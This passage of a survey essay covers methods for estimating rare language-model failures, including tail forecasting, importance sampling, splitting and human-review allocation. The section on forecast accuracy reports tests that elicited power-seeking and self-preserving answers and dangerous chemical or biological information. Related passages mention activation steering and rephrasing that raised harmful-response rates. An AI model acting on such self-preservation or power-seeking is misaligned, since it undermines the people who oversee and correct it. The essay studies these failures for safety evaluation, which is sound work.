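Models can also perform better on higher-stakes cases. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) classifies 6,632 of 32,155 medical recommendations as safety-critical, meaning that a mistake could cause death or severe harm within days. Every model detected these more often than recommendations in general. This may be because doctors write more about mistakes that kill people, in which case training data would also contain more about them. However, the gap between detecting a recommendation and following it was even larger in the safety-critical group.

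### Testing rare dangers on purpose

Developers can build tests for rare dangers instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. OpenAI built a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three kinds of distress. Finding 1,000 messages with signs of psychosis or mania by random sampling would take about 10 million messages. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) presents a similar test for medicine, with 1,100 queries that are all high-risk.

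Such tests can't measure how often a system fails in use. OpenAI's updated GPT-5 gave acceptable responses to 92% of the difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version, but this doesn't mean that 8% of real conversations of this kind go wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. This lowers the old model's score, so the improvement may look larger than it would on typical cases.

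Deliberate sampling also works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Every developer's list includes suicide, but probably not an unsafe anaesthetic for a patient with porphyria or a missed deadline under a state tenancy law, and there are far too many cases like these to write a test for each. The argument that evaluators under-sample the riskiest queries is most convincing for these obscure, specialised and consequential questions.

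### Data that would settle the question

A proper test of the argument would take a random sample of real queries and record how often the model's training text mentions each query's subject together with the answer, whether the model's answer was right, and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Experts would have to rate the harm before they saw the model's answer, because a single safety score like the one in the ChatGPT health study combines the chance of an error with the harm it would do.

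Each existing study lacks at least one of these measurements. Braslavski and colleagues and Dahl and colleagues compare prominence with error but don't measure harm. OpenAI estimates how common certain dangerous conversations are, but not how obscure their subjects are or how often the model gets a fact wrong. The study of 2,000 patients with genetic diseases covers rarity and error in a field where the stakes are high throughout, but it uses published patient records, which may look quite different from what people type into a chatbot.

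With all three measurements, researchers could sort the queries by obscurity and compare each group's share of the expected harm with its share of existing test questions. If the most obscure tenth accounted for 30% of the harm and 2% of the test questions, the argument would be right. If it accounted for 5% of the harm, evaluators would do better to spend their time on common medical questions.

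Developers have both the queries and the training text, so they could do this now. Outsiders could attempt a rough version with donated conversations and the published training text of the OLMo models. Either way, the sample would have to be large, because if one query in 1,000 is both obscure and dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten such queries.

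## Can the rate of rare failures be estimated from few tests?

If a test of 1,000 queries produces no failures, the failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, but the result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. One query might get a bad answer once in a billion attempts and another once in 200, yet both will usually pass if tried once. Jones and colleagues use these differences in probability to forecast future failures.

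One method scores each query by its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, rather than as a pass or fail. Researchers can estimate this probability by asking the same query many times and measuring the share of bad responses. For one exact response, they can also multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive tokens. This takes a single run and works even when the probability is tiny.

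The highest probability in a batch of queries tends to rise with the size of the batch, because a larger batch is more likely to include an especially risky query. The method measures how fast it rises within a small test and extends the trend:

−log(−log p) = c + d log n

Here p is the highest probability, n is the number of queries, and c and d are the constants that fit the test results best. In an invented example, the highest probability is 0.0001 in 100 queries and 0.001 in 1,000. With natural logarithms, the line continues as follows:

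| Queries | −log(−log p) | −log p | Highest probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 3.89 | 0.02 |

The second column rises by 0.29 with each tenfold increase in queries, and undoing the two logarithms gives the forecasts. The double logarithm keeps every forecast between 0 and 1, whereas a probability that kept growing tenfold would reach 1 at a million queries and then 10, which is impossible.

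A single test can provide several points for the line. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest probability, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities, so a few unusual queries can change its slope. If the highest probability in 1,000 queries had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 0.06, nearly three times the original forecast.

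The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the transformed probabilities follow the Gumbel pattern, which produces a straight line. They chose it partly by analogy with the way models improve during training, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

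### How far off were the forecasts?

The main experiments tested Claude models from 2024 on 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, each in up to 100,000 versions. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 test queries and compared those forecasts with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries, not just the riskiest.

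The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the simpler method. Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the forecasts' typical error from a factor of about 100 to about 22, while the simpler method hardly improved.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. For the typical error to be as high as 50, many of the other forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000. But most of the probabilities were very small, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

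The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so these forecasts tend to be too high, and more so the further ahead they extend.

The main experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

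They also tested whether different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points, respectively, when no instruction in the test had pushed the probability of such an answer above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

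If each of 10,000 queries has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk based on 1,000 test queries were typically off by a factor of about 20. Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many queries as they tested, so a forecast for a billion queries would extrapolate much further than they checked.

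### Making failures more frequent

Forecasting requires good estimates of small probabilities, and direct sampling is a slow way to get them. If a model gives a bad response once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts will usually produce none.

Importance sampling can estimate the rate of a rare failure from fewer tests by making the failure more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose researchers alter a model so that each bad response is 100 times as likely, and 1,000 attempts now produce ten. They count each as one hundredth of a failure, which gives an estimated rate for the original model of 10 × 0.01/1,000, or one in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this by steering the activations of small open models towards harmful responses. They matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10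 to 20 times fewer samples.

In an earlier study, from 2024, Wu and Hilton varied the input instead, estimating how often a small model would choose a particular next token when given random strings of tokens. Some targets came up only about once in a billion inputs, and they ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true rates. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens and so returned an estimate of zero. Another method split recorded activations into two parts and recombined them, turning n examples into n². It avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, apparently because it treats the two parts as independent.

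### Reaching a rare event in stages

Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose a failure has a chance of one in a million. Researchers start with 1,000 random cases, score how close each comes to failing, and keep the top tenth. They make varied copies of these until they have 1,000 again, raise the bar to the level that a tenth of the new cases reach, and repeat. If a tenth of the cases in the sixth round fail, the estimate is

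0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

from about 6,000 cases instead of several million. The copies have to stay typical of the original source, apart from being above the bar, or the multiplication gives the wrong answer.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. They varied a model's activations instead of its text and scored how close the target token came to being the model's top-ranked output. This produced fewer estimates of zero than searching for inputs. But the models had only one, two or four layers, and some of the activations may not correspond to any possible text.

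*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method that needs only a model's responses, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often the models produced extremely long responses. However, the prompts were strings of tokens that a program generated from random numbers. The researchers caution that the results allow comparisons between models but don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

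### Weighted ensembles

Weighted-ensemble sampling changes which partly written responses the model continues, but leaves the model and the query unchanged. Suppose the model begins 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them seem to be heading towards a failure. The program replaces the ten with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, and cuts the other 990 to 500 that share the remaining 0.99. If five of the 500 copies end in failure, and none of the other responses do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.01/500, or one in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average however the program sorts the responses, but poor sorting makes it vary more.

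Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, first tested this on a tiny story-writing model that continued one opening with toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, one version of their method gave an average estimate of 1.25 in 100,000. The standard deviation between runs was 2.07 in 100,000, larger than the estimate itself, so the close agreement is partly luck and a single run could be badly wrong. The method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling would have for the same precision, a much smaller reduction than Angell and colleagues report.

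The method also did well on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model. In the three categories of harmful request that Liu and colleagues highlight, its average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. These averages come from only five runs, and the failures weren't very rare, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes after the test. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story and reused the same samples, the estimate from the steered model was 58% too low, while three of the four weighted-ensemble versions stayed within about 2% of the reference rate. Such ensembles could be useful if, for example, experts later decided to count misleading omissions as errors.

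### Scoring the estimates

Comparing these methods requires a rule for how bad each error is. Existing rules that treat a tenfold error alike at every level of rarity break down when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu propose one that doesn't:

loss = q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

Here q is the true probability and p is the estimate. The factor in front makes a tenfold error count about the same whether the event happens once in 100,000 inputs or once in a billion. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero.

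The value of α sets how heavily the rule penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, it penalizes a tenfold error equally in either direction. At α = 2, it penalizes a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as much as a tenfold overestimate, ignoring the small effect of ε. The rule is also "proper", meaning that reporting an honest best estimate gives the lowest expected loss.

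The better method depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombination won because it rarely underestimated. A developer who fears a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombination, while one who has to investigate every alarm might prefer splitting.

The rule can compare methods only where researchers already know the true rate. For a one-in-a-billion event, even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples, so the estimate of the "true" rate has a standard error of about 48% of the rate itself.

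### When the test leaves out obscure queries

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. In the invented example, the forecast was that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would have a 0.02 probability of failure. Suppose that 100 of those queries concern rare diseases, that the model has a 40% chance of getting each one wrong, and that the test contained none of them. The true highest probability is then at least 0.4, and the rare-disease queries alone produce about 40 wrong answers. The forecast misses this because it extrapolates from a line fitted to the riskiest common queries.

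Sampling test queries at random from real use would only partly solve the problem, because a sample of 1,000 could easily miss a group this rare. Even if it included a rare-disease question, the other nine points on the line would probably come from common questions. The method works best when risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to extreme ones, but obscure cases may form a separate group with a much higher error rate.

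Small differences in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to bypass safeguards, and for one request, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45%. A test that covers the right subjects but not the ways people ask about them could therefore miss serious risks.

Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past queries or a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the model is in use. This would help with gradual changes, but an obscure subject that hasn't come up yet would still be missing from the tests. A developer could make a separate forecast for obscure queries, but would first have to collect enough of them.

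### Have researchers applied these methods to factual errors?

Rare failure rates have been estimated from few tests in a limited way. The most rigorous example uses school mathematics, where a program can calculate the right answer. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in nine word problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. It found that errors clustered around particular values. On a problem about juggling balls, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, made about 82% of its errors when one of the fractions was 2/7.

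Kim and colleagues' program learns which values tend to cause failures, samples them more often and corrects for the oversampling afterwards. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for equally precise results. It also revealed differences that an ordinary score wouldn't show. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures, so their results don't cover the rarest errors.

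Errors about people and places are also concentrated, mostly among those with few page views, so a similar search might find them quickly. But the search would need the correct answer to each question, which is often hard to find for obscure subjects.

Angell and colleagues studied hallucinations closer to those that obscure subjects provoke. They used 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the nonexistent Pacific Tree Octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, but it helped less than with rarer behaviours because the two models hallucinated fairly often. Another language model judged the responses without a reference answer. It may flag an invented octopus, but it could easily mark a plausible wrong dose for a rare disease as correct.

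Testing models on invented subjects requires no reference answers, since any detail a model gives about them is false. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses invented subjects as a stand-in for rare concepts and reports that models behave similarly on both. But the models tested in HalluHard declined questions about invented items more readily than questions about real, obscure ones, so an error rate measured on invented subjects could underestimate the rate for real ones.

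None of these studies estimates how often a model is wrong about real but obscure people, places or diseases. False alarms from an automatic judge would limit how rare an error they could measure, because a method that steers its tests towards failures will also steer them towards correct answers that the judge marks as wrong.

For many obscure subjects, though, rare-event methods aren't necessary, because models often answer the queries wrongly even though the queries themselves are rare. If a model gets 30% of such questions wrong, 100 questions with known answers are enough to estimate the rate to within about 9 percentage points. The methods are more useful for common questions with high stakes, such as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, where the right answer is well known and a model might get it wrong only once in 100,000 attempts.

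## How should limited human review be divided?

Most ways of estimating a failure rate still depend on people who can recognise a wrong answer. For an obscure subject, that usually means a specialist with little time. An organisation can use that time to check a sample of answers and estimate how much harm the system does overall, or to prevent harm by checking particular answers before they reach anyone.

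Estimating the error rate and stopping harmful errors call for different rules about which answers to review. A good estimate requires checking some answers that are probably fine, because otherwise nobody would know how often such answers are wrong. A reviewer trying to stop harmful errors would mostly be wasting time on them.

### Measuring total harm

In this invented example, an evaluator can make 1,000 checks and divides a system's queries into three strata, groups that the evaluator samples and measures separately. The loss is the harm that one wrong answer does, in arbitrary units.

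| Stratum | Share of queries | Error rate | Loss per error | Expected harm per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 95% | 2% | 1 | 19,000 |
| Obscure, low-stakes | 4.9% | 30% | 1 | 14,700 |
| Obscure, high-stakes | 0.1% | 30% | 1,000 | 300,000 |

The total harm is about 0.33 units per query. The evaluator doesn't know this figure, and estimates it by multiplying each stratum's share W by its loss L and its measured error rate, then adding the results.

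Measured error rates vary by chance. If a stratum's true error rate is p, the standard deviation of a single check is s = √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.14 for a rate of 2% and 0.46 for a rate of 30%. With n checks, the stratum adds

(W × L × s)²/n

to the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error. One more check lowers this by roughly (W × L × s)²/n². If an extra check helped more in one stratum than in another, the evaluator could improve the estimate by moving a check there. At the best division, an extra check therefore helps equally everywhere, which means that W × L × s/n is the same in every stratum. The number of checks in each stratum should be proportional to

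W × L × s.

If the loss is left out, this is the rule the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for dividing a survey sample. The table compares it with proportional sampling, which divides reviews according to each stratum's share of queries.

| Stratum | W × L × s | Proportional sampling | Loss-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.133 | 950 | 217 |
| Obscure, low-stakes | 0.022 | 49 | 37 |
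| Obscure, high-stakes | 0.458 | 1 | 747 |

(The last column adds up to 1,001 because of rounding.)

The loss-weighted rule cuts the standard error from about 0.46 to 0.02. With proportional sampling, the estimate depends almost entirely on the single high-stakes check. The true value is 0.33, but the estimate will be about 0.03 if that answer is right and about 1.03 if it is wrong. Proportional sampling would need about 560,000 checks to be as precise as the loss-weighted rule.

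The evaluator has to weight the results by each stratum's real share of queries, because about 24% of the answers checked under the loss-weighted rule will be wrong, compared with 3.4% of all the system's answers.

### When the guesses are wrong

The evaluator has to guess the loss and error rate for each stratum before the checks begin, because the rule depends on both. The next table shows what happens when a guess for the high-stakes stratum is wrong. The true values for that stratum are still a loss of 1,000 and an error rate of 30%.

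| Guess for the high-stakes stratum | High-stakes checks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 747 | 0.019 |
| Loss of 10,000 | 967 | 0.031 |
| Loss of 100 | 228 | 0.031 |
| Loss of 10 | 29 | 0.086 |
| Error rate of 1% | 390 | 0.024 |
| Error rate of 0% | 0 | No estimate possible |

Even a tenfold mistake about the loss does limited damage. Assuming that the system never fails on these queries is more dangerous, because the rule then assigns them no checks. The evaluator would miss 90% of the harm, and the results would not reveal the mistake.

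A minimum of 100 checks per stratum protects against this. It keeps the standard error to about 0.046 even if the evaluator guesses an error rate of zero. If the guesses are correct, the minimum raises the standard error only from 0.0194 to 0.0198.

Checking more answers can't correct a wrong estimate of the loss from each error, because checks measure only how often answers are wrong. If a high-stakes error actually does 100 units of harm, the true total is 0.06 per query, not 0.33. Publishing the error rate for each stratum lets readers recalculate the total with their own loss estimates.

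### Using models to choose what people check

In active testing, a "surrogate" model that takes little compute to run helps decide which answers people check. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a surrogate to predict where the model under test will do badly, and sample those items more often. They then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as in importance sampling.

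The method typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25–50% compared with random sampling, even when the surrogate was a tenth the size of the model under test. However, the tasks were simple classifications, such as whether a film review is positive. The method also did badly in one case because many of the dataset's reference labels were wrong. The same problem could arise with obscure subjects, where reliable answers are hard to find.

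The method also failed to beat random sampling when *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to models that write out their answers. If the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the model being tested, the question is unlikely to be selected. If it is selected, its large weight can distort the whole estimate.

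They therefore grouped questions by how much the surrogate's answers varied over ten attempts, and used this variation to approximate Neyman's rule. They checked at least one question from every group. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15–28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. On one benchmark, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random.

To limit the influence of the surrogate's mistakes, the researchers added a constant of 0.75 to the estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5. As a result, no question can be more than about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as another. This caution makes sense for an average in which every question counts equally. But in the three-stratum example, the best division checks high-stakes queries at more than 3,000 times the rate of everyday ones, so the formula has to include the loss separately.

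Automatic scores can also direct human checks away from errors. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing 250 human labels among 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. They wanted to estimate how many answers their cited sources supported. An automatic judge scored every answer, and the researchers sorted the answers into ten strata by score.

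They then used the judge's scores to predict how much human verdicts would vary in each stratum. Allocating labels according to these predictions improved the estimate for 13 of the 19 systems compared with proportional sampling. In the best case the squared error fell by 49.5%, and in the worst it rose by 71.7%. There, the judge's scores implied near certainty that the answers in its top stratum had support, so the rule cut the stratum's labels from 25 to 5, but people found support for only 77% of those answers.

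A judge that is overconfident about obscure subjects could cause the same problem. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with a simpler division, which assigns checks to each stratum in proportion to its weight in the final estimate. When the aim is to measure harm, that weight is the stratum's share of queries times the loss. This division requires no guess about error rates. In the three-stratum example, it gives 475, 25 and 500 checks and a standard error of 0.022, close to the minimum possible of 0.019.

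### Combining human checks with automatic ones

An automatic judge can rate far more answers than people can, and a small number of human checks can correct for its bias. Suppose a judge approves 98% of 5,000 high-stakes answers. People check 200 of these and approve 70%, while the judge approved 97% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate is therefore about 27 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 98 − 27, or 71%.

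This method is called prediction-powered inference. A judge may be accurate on everyday questions but approve almost any plausible answer about a rare disease, so one correction for all queries wouldn't suit both. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) make a separate correction in each stratum. They also give the judge less weight where its ratings poorly predict human verdicts. If the ratings are useless in a stratum, the estimate there relies on the human checks alone.

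The correction may add little once the strata are based on the judge's scores. In the comparison by Liu, Zou and colleagues, the best possible linear correction reduced squared error by a further 1.0–5.3%. An evaluator with few human labels may therefore gain more from choosing good strata than from a complicated correction.

### When is an answer worth reviewing?

To catch errors before they reach someone, a system has to decide which answers to escalate, or send to a person. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the chance that a reviewer would correct the error, and c the cost of the review. A review is worthwhile if

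p × r × L > c.

Suppose the effort of a review is equivalent to 5 units of harm and a reviewer corrects 80% of errors. In the three-stratum example, a review prevents an average of 0.016 units of harm on an everyday query, 0.24 on an obscure low-stakes one and 240 on an obscure high-stakes one. Only the last is worth the effort. When an error would cause 1,000 units of harm, any answer with more than about a 0.6% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing. That includes an answer given with 99% confidence, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

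*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses a similar rule to moderate online content. One model makes a decision, and a second estimates the chance that it is right, using signals such as the first model's stated confidence and whether it reports missing evidence. If this estimate falls below a threshold based on the costs of an error and of a review, the system sends the decision to a human reviewer. The cost of a review is based on the reviewer's time and hourly pay.

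The cost of an error is harder to determine, especially if the error could kill someone. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, assigns a cost to some failures and sets limits on the probability of others. A hospital could use this approach to compare the cost of an unnecessary test with the cost of a review, but set a fixed limit on the rate of dangerous dosing errors.

How likely a reviewer is to correct an error also matters. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that an answer's priority for review should depend on how likely it is to be wrong, how easily someone can fix it, how much harm it could do and how many resources the review would take. In a test where reviewers could check 20% of answers, ranking by all four factors left users exposed to about as many wrong answers as ranking by risk alone. The full ranking did better on a second measure, but that result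 depends on assumptions about which types of error people can fix.

### Learning when to defer

In "learning to defer", a system learns when to answer and when to hand over to an expert. Early versions learned from a fixed set of labelled cases. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that learns during use and whose experts may have a backlog.

In their analysis, the loss from a deferral includes the effort of the review and the delay it causes for later cases. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 100 units and a deferral a loss of 5, the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 95%. If a long queue raises the loss from a deferral to 20, the threshold falls to 80%.

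The system gets feedback on the model's accuracy only when it defers an answer to an expert. If a few early results make the model look too reliable at some level of confidence, the system may stop deferring answers at that level and never correct the error. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it defers more at first and less as expert verdicts accumulate. In tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, accounting for the queue of cases awaiting review was important when the experts couldn't always keep up.

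The algorithm would need changes before it could protect people with obscure high-stakes queries. It treats every wrong answer as equally serious and assumes that experts are always right. It also learns a single accuracy for each level of confidence. If the model is right about famous subjects and wrong about obscure ones at the same stated confidence, that figure will be an average that hides the errors on obscure subjects. An organisation could reduce the risk of missing such errors by sending some accepted answers to reviewers at random, regardless of confidence.

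When several experts are available, the system also has to choose the right one. Training it to do so normally requires an answer from every expert on every training case, which is expensive if they are medical specialists. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents a method that reduces this cost by asking only some of the experts about each training case.

### Why most alarms are false

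Even an accurate detector of rare dangers produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one query in 1,000 is dangerous to answer wrongly. A detector recognises 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million queries:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 900 | 100 |
| Not dangerous | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged queries (about 8%) are dangerous. If the model answers 30% of the dangerous ones wrongly, about one review in 40 will find one of these errors.

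These reviews may still be worthwhile. With a loss of 1,000, a flagged query has an expected harm of about 25 units, compared with 0.02 for an everyday query. If a reviewer corrects 80% of errors, each review prevents about 20 units of harm, four times the cost of 5 units assumed above. But at five minutes per review, a service with a million queries a day would need about 900 hours of review daily, or more than 100 full-time reviewers.

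Reducing false alarms would help far more with the workload than catching the remaining dangerous queries. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless queries, 47% of its alarms would be real, compared with 9% if it caught every dangerous query but still wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. A slower second check on the flagged queries could remove many false alarms, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the detector.

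An evaluator who uses this detector to define the strata and checks 250 unflagged answers has about a 98% chance of seeing none of the 100 missed queries. The estimate of total harm will therefore usually be about 9% too low.

### What should trigger a review?

A system can use several signs to decide which answers need review. If a tenant in New South Wales asks a chatbot when a landlord must return a deposit, a popularity trigger would probably miss the query because tenancy deposits are a common subject. A familiarity probe might also miss it because the question contains no unfamiliar name.

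A rule that escalates all questions about tenancy law would catch it, along with many questions that the model can answer correctly. Disagreement between two models might reveal the problem, but if both learned mainly from American sources, they could give the same wrong legal rule.

Popularity, familiarity and disagreement may indicate that an answer is wrong, while the topic is a better guide to how much harm an error would do. A system needs both kinds of information to estimate expected harm. A rule based only on signs of error would send reviewers many questions about minor painters, and one based only on topic would send them every routine question about paracetamol.

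There is little direct evidence about which sign of doubt works best for obscure subjects. Brzezinka reports that a familiarity probe was a better filter than page views for Bielik-11B, but the probe scored 0.662 and page views scored 0.606 on a measure where lower is better. Because these figures contradict the claim, the comparison doesn't show which filter is better.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, gives clearer support for using internal signals. It tested how to choose which answers to review when people can check 10–30% of them. For models that tended to commit to an answer even when wrong, a probe caught more errors at every review rate than any method based on the models' outputs. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose outputs were informative, the probe did about as well as the best combination of output signals.

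The researchers also tried reviewing the visibly uncertain answers first and using the probe to choose the rest. For Llama, this caught 16% of the confident errors, compared with 26% for the probe alone, because 80% of the reviews went to visibly uncertain answers. A reviewer who starts with those answers may therefore have little time left for confident errors, which users are least likely to notice.

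It can also help the reviewer to know why a case was escalated. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a three-stage system in which each stage can query a language model up to 100 times. The system escalates a message either because a model has detected a danger or because the models fail to reach a label, but it doesn't tell the clinician which. An unresolved message can use all 300 queries before it reaches the clinician. The researchers suggest sending such cases to a person sooner and recording why.

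### How many errors get through?

One medical system shows the trade-off between workload and missed errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model classified 1,000 scans and made 34 errors. The system withheld 18 predictions, 12 of which were wrong. Reviewers would have checked only six correct predictions, but 22 of the 34 errors would have gone unreviewed.

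*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports the opposite arrangement, in which experts review most cases. After the image resolution changed, a classifier of gastrointestinal images was right in 68% of cases. Its accuracy rose to 85% when it handled only the quarter of cases with the most certain predictions and left the rest to experts. Even in that quarter, its sensitivity was only 61%, so it still missed many abnormalities.

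Neither study measured what happened after the experts took over. The usual calculation assumes they would perform as well as they do without AI, which may be wrong.

### When reviewers also lack knowledge

A reviewer who knows little about a subject can make a model's answers less accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 obscure questions and gets 30 wrong. If a reviewer corrects 20% of the wrong answers but also changes 10% of the right ones to wrong, the review removes six errors and adds seven.

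Inaccurate reviewers also distort the measured error rate. If they catch only 60% of errors and never mark a correct answer wrong, a true error rate of 30% will appear to be 18%. Having them check more answers will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this bias.

Specialists can struggle with the same cases as the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time on conditions that an AI usually assessed correctly, and 62% of the time on conditions it usually got wrong. The uncertainty in both figures is large, but people designing a system that defers its hardest cases to experts probably can't count on the experts' usual accuracy.

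The study's main aim was to find out how clinicians react when an AI withholds a prediction. The AI, which was not a language model, used chest X-rays and other patient data to estimate the chances of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each condition has its own standard treatment, and a patient could have any combination of the three.

Each clinician first assessed three written cases without AI, then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld predictions that were likely to mislead and instead displayed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians had to confirm that they understood the message didn't mean the condition was absent. The table gives the results for the conditions where the AI was usually wrong.

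| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Misleading predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

(The last two columns are shares of the conditions that the patient didn't have and did have, respectively.)

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Another possibility is that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other two conditions.

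The results for diagnoses were more favourable. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, was 63% without AI, 53% with the misleading predictions and 62% when the system withheld them. Clinicians missed 46% of diagnoses when the system deferred, compared with 39% without AI, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed to the rise in missed treatments. It probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since the same clinicians didn't miss more treatments where the AI's predictions were accurate. The study also used short written cases, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients.

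The system used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which no real system could do. Clinicians still missed needed treatments, so a better detector wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Experience with decision-support software might help. Among clinicians who had used it before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points for the others. But the study wasn't large enough to test that difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

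Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, arguing that withholding poor predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI in a setting where accuracy may be lower for some groups of patients. Their conclusion is compatible with that of Jabbour and colleagues, who also found that withholding misleading predictions led to better decisions than showing them, although clinicians still performed worse than they did without AI.

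### The case for common questions

In the three-stratum example, high-stakes queries account for most of the harm because each error on them does 1,000 times as much harm as an everyday error. If each did only about 63 times as much, high-stakes errors and everyday errors would do equal harm in total. An organisation that can't defend its estimate of the harm per error therefore can't be sure that obscure queries should take up most of its evaluation budget.

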